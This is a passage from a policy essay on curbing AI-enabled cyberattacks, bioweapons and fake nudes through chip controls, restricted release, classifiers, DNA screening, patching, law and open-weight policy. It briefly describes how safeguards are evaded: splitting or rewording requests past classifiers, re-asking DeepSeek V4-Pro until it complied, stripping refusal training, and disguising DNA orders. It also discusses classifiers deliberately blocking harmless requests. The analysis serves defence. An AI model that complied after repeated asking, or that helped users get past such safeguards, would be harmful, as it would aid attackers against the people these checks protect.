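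| Act | Detection, criminal law | Criminal law | Criminal law |
| Reach a victim | Backups, isolating infected machines | Disease monitoring, vaccines | Removal by platforms |

These are at least three separate targets, because screening DNA orders doesn't protect a hospital's computers, and neither screening orders nor repairing those computers helps a teenager whose classmate has turned her photo into a fake nude. Tools at the first two steps act on the model itself and could help with all three, but a criminal can often avoid them by switching to another model.

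In a made-up example, 100 criminals attack companies each month, and 30 succeed using the best closed model, which is available only through its developer's service. If all 100 used an older open-weight model, which anyone can download, 20 would succeed. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would therefore prevent only 10 successful attacks, because the criminals would switch to the open-weight model. Repairing half of the companies' weak systems would prevent 15, and doing both would prevent 20.

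### Why chip controls do little here

Chip controls make it harder to train a model, but most criminals use models that others have trained. An attack that used 100 million tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training the model took 600,000 times as many. A single server with eight H100s could do the attack's computing in about seven hours if it ran as efficiently as in training. The American rule on remote rental applies only to computing power above that of about 95 such servers.

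Criminals are already working this way. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes NCSC officials as saying that attackers combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models through accounts that aren't the buyer's own. Security teams wrote the hacking software to test defences. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the criminal named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Ninety minutes later, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how a system handled database queries.

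Supporters of chip controls can answer that the open models of the next few years are a bigger worry than today's. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so limiting China's chips could delay when dangerous abilities reach the public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models. In the earlier illustration, halving China's chips added 3.6 months to its delay. That would lengthen a six-month gap by more than half, giving people more time to repair software. However, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap narrowed while the controls were in force, though it might have narrowed faster without them.

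Chips also limit how many attacks a criminal can run at once. With the example model, 1,000 attacks a day would take about 2,300 H100s. But cheaper models need far less computing power. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network. At the lower price, 1,000 attempts cost about $1,200. Export licences can't do much to prevent these attacks, because the criminal can rent chips in the United States. Customer checks by cloud providers are better suited to catching him, at least when he needs enough chips to stand out from other customers.

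### Restricting who gets the model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it publicly. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a model as good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. One flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine.

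Finding flaws turned out to be easier than fixing them. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Restricted release gave maintainers a head start, but they had too few people to use it fully.

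Restricting release put defenders outside the programme at a disadvantage. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind. At most about one in a thousand of them had access, and Anthropic, a private company, had chosen which ones. Restricted release also works only until somebody else releases a similar model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

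### Safeguards and user checks

Later in June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A company with only one version has to apply the same restrictions to attackers and defenders. Offering a second version to users it has checked makes it easier to limit misuse while allowing legitimate use.

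The safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says it deliberately made them cautious and that they sometimes block harmless requests. Such false alarms are hard to avoid when few users are dangerous. Suppose a million people ask about biology in a week and ten of them are planning harm. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop nine dangerous users and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Blocking that many legitimate users may be justified to prevent an epidemic, but it would not be justified to prevent petty fraud. Developers therefore need different settings for different kinds of misuse.

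Attackers can get past a classifier by splitting a task into parts that look harmless, or by rewording a request until it works. It is hard to know how often they succeed, because the best public tests measure what models can do without these safeguards. AISI's December 2026 post on its Zero Energy test reports that, in every completed run, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the median cost of a successful attack with GPT-6.2 Astra as $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show how much depends on those safeguards but don't measure how well they work.

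User checks let a company relax its safeguards for people with a legitimate need for the help. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, security professionals can search for flaws or test networks without some of the usual restrictions. These checks mostly burden people who can't easily prove what they do, such as students and volunteers who maintain software. They may also have to reveal confidential work.

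User verification also fails if a verified customer sells the account or loses control of it. Resale weakens classifiers less, because they examine each request regardless of who sends it. Companies therefore have reason to keep some classifiers running even for verified users, and to look for accounts whose use suddenly changes.

Checking users' nationality is a poor substitute for checking what they do. After the June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls might serve a military aim, but they would not stop an American criminal, and they would block a security engineer at a Canadian hospital.

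### Screening DNA orders

For biological weapons, the third step may be the best place to intervene. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and troubleshooting laboratory work. But an attacker still needs materials and practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. This shows that good written answers don't automatically produce good laboratory work, though the result may be out of date because today's models are much better.

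Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for any match. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who have about 80% of the world market, do this voluntarily. Most customers barely notice the screening, but researchers who study dangerous viruses face questions and delays, and the companies must pay experts to review false matches. A company that doesn't screen can therefore charge less, which is a good argument for making screening compulsory.

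Screening can fail if an attacker disguises an order or spreads it among several companies. In an experiment published in 2024 and approved by the FBI, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. AI can also redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested this without making any of the proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser can avoid the companies, so the machines need similar checks.

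Despite these weaknesses, screening is a good tool. It works whichever AI model the attacker used, and it has almost no effect on chip sales or competition between developers. Under Mundell's principle, it is a fairly clear choice for addressing biological misuse. American policy has nevertheless been slow. A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

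### Repairing software and catching intruders

Software repair is similarly well suited to preventing cyberattacks. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn's attacks was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The hacking tools are also "noisy": they try so many things so quickly that a watchful defender should notice (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), though future tools may be harder to detect.

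AI is already speeding up repairs to software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The Linux project patched more than 1,000 flaws in its kernel, the core of the operating system, in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

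A patch only helps the people who install it. Installing patches takes time and can break other software, and Johnson mentions recent outages that seem partly due to widespread patching. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days, which would be hard for a small clinic with one technician. Some old equipment can't receive updates. The NCSC advises replacing it or bringing it back into support, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, but the owner may not have the money. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

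Governments could reduce this imbalance by paying for repairs where the owner would bear only part of the damage from an attack. An attack on a small software library can harm millions of people who have never paid its maintainers. Funding maintainers and replacing old hospital equipment would reduce misuse whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or no AI.

### Criminal law and narrow bans

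Criminal law places little burden on ordinary users if lawmakers define the offence carefully, but broad laws against hacking can deter researchers from looking for flaws they would have reported. Police can rarely arrest an anonymous hacker abroad, especially one who works for a foreign government. Martin notes that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the hacking tool that drew the most attention in November. Punishment after a biological attack would not undo the harm, but laws against preparing one let police act earlier.

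Image abuse is better suited to criminal law because the offender is often someone the victim knows, such as a classmate or a former partner. America's Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The short deadline helps victims, but it gives platforms a reason to delete lawful images without checking complaints properly.

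The European Union has gone further by restricting the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An app for undressing people without their consent has hardly any legitimate use, so the EU can ban it outright without first working out who each user is. A ban on hacking tools, by contrast, would harm the security teams that use them. Lawmakers still have to protect people such as artists and medical illustrators, who may use general image models to depict nudity lawfully.

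The ban is too new to have shown results. It may drive the apps out of mainstream app stores and cut them off from payment companies, which would stop many casual users. It won't stop someone who runs an open image model on their own computer or uses a foreign website that ignores European law. General tools can also be used for abuse on a much larger scale than specialised apps. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. An app ban therefore needs to be combined with safeguards in general models.

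### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest to control because their developers can't monitor users, close accounts or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually undo that training. Often they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers kept asking until it complied.

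Open models catch up with closed ones sooner on some tests than on others. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. In July Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), whereas the best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. In another test, on flaws in Chrome's code, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about half the tasks.

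The case for publishing weights is strong too. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Businesses can adapt it cheaply, which helps them compete with the few companies that lead the industry. They also know that nobody can cut off their access, whereas the American government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Independent researchers need weights for some kinds of safety research, including some of AISI's own.

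If a government can only decide whether developers may publish model weights, it must use one instrument to prevent misuse, protect competition and support research. A developer can't publish weights for medicine without also making them available for hacking. A strict limit on publication would protect possible victims but give the largest closed developers more power over everyone else, and a loose one would do the opposite.

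Developers can reduce the conflict by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model remained ignorant of the subject even after they trained it on 300 million tokens of such text, although it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because a model that writes and repairs code well has already learned much of what an attacker needs. For image models, removing sexual images and pictures of children may help, though users can later train a model on their own images.

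Developers could also delay publishing the weights of a model that is unusually good at hacking until defenders have used it to repair important software. During the delay, vetted researchers could study the weights in a secure facility, and a government could protect competition by providing public compute or helping small developers. Preventing misuse, supporting research and protecting competition would then each have their own instrument. These measures would not replace everything that open release offers, since a company that wants to run the newest model privately would still have to wait.

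No one country can enforce such a delay everywhere. If the United States or Britain stopped its own developers from publishing, criminals could still download Kimi K3 or its successor, and domestic open developers would have lost business for little gain in security. An agreement with China would work better. China's hospitals and power stations are vulnerable too, so it has some reason to agree, but its companies gain customers abroad by giving their models away. The NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will reach the hacking ability seen in AISI's December test. That leaves little time to negotiate an agreement or to replace the equipment that nobody can patch.
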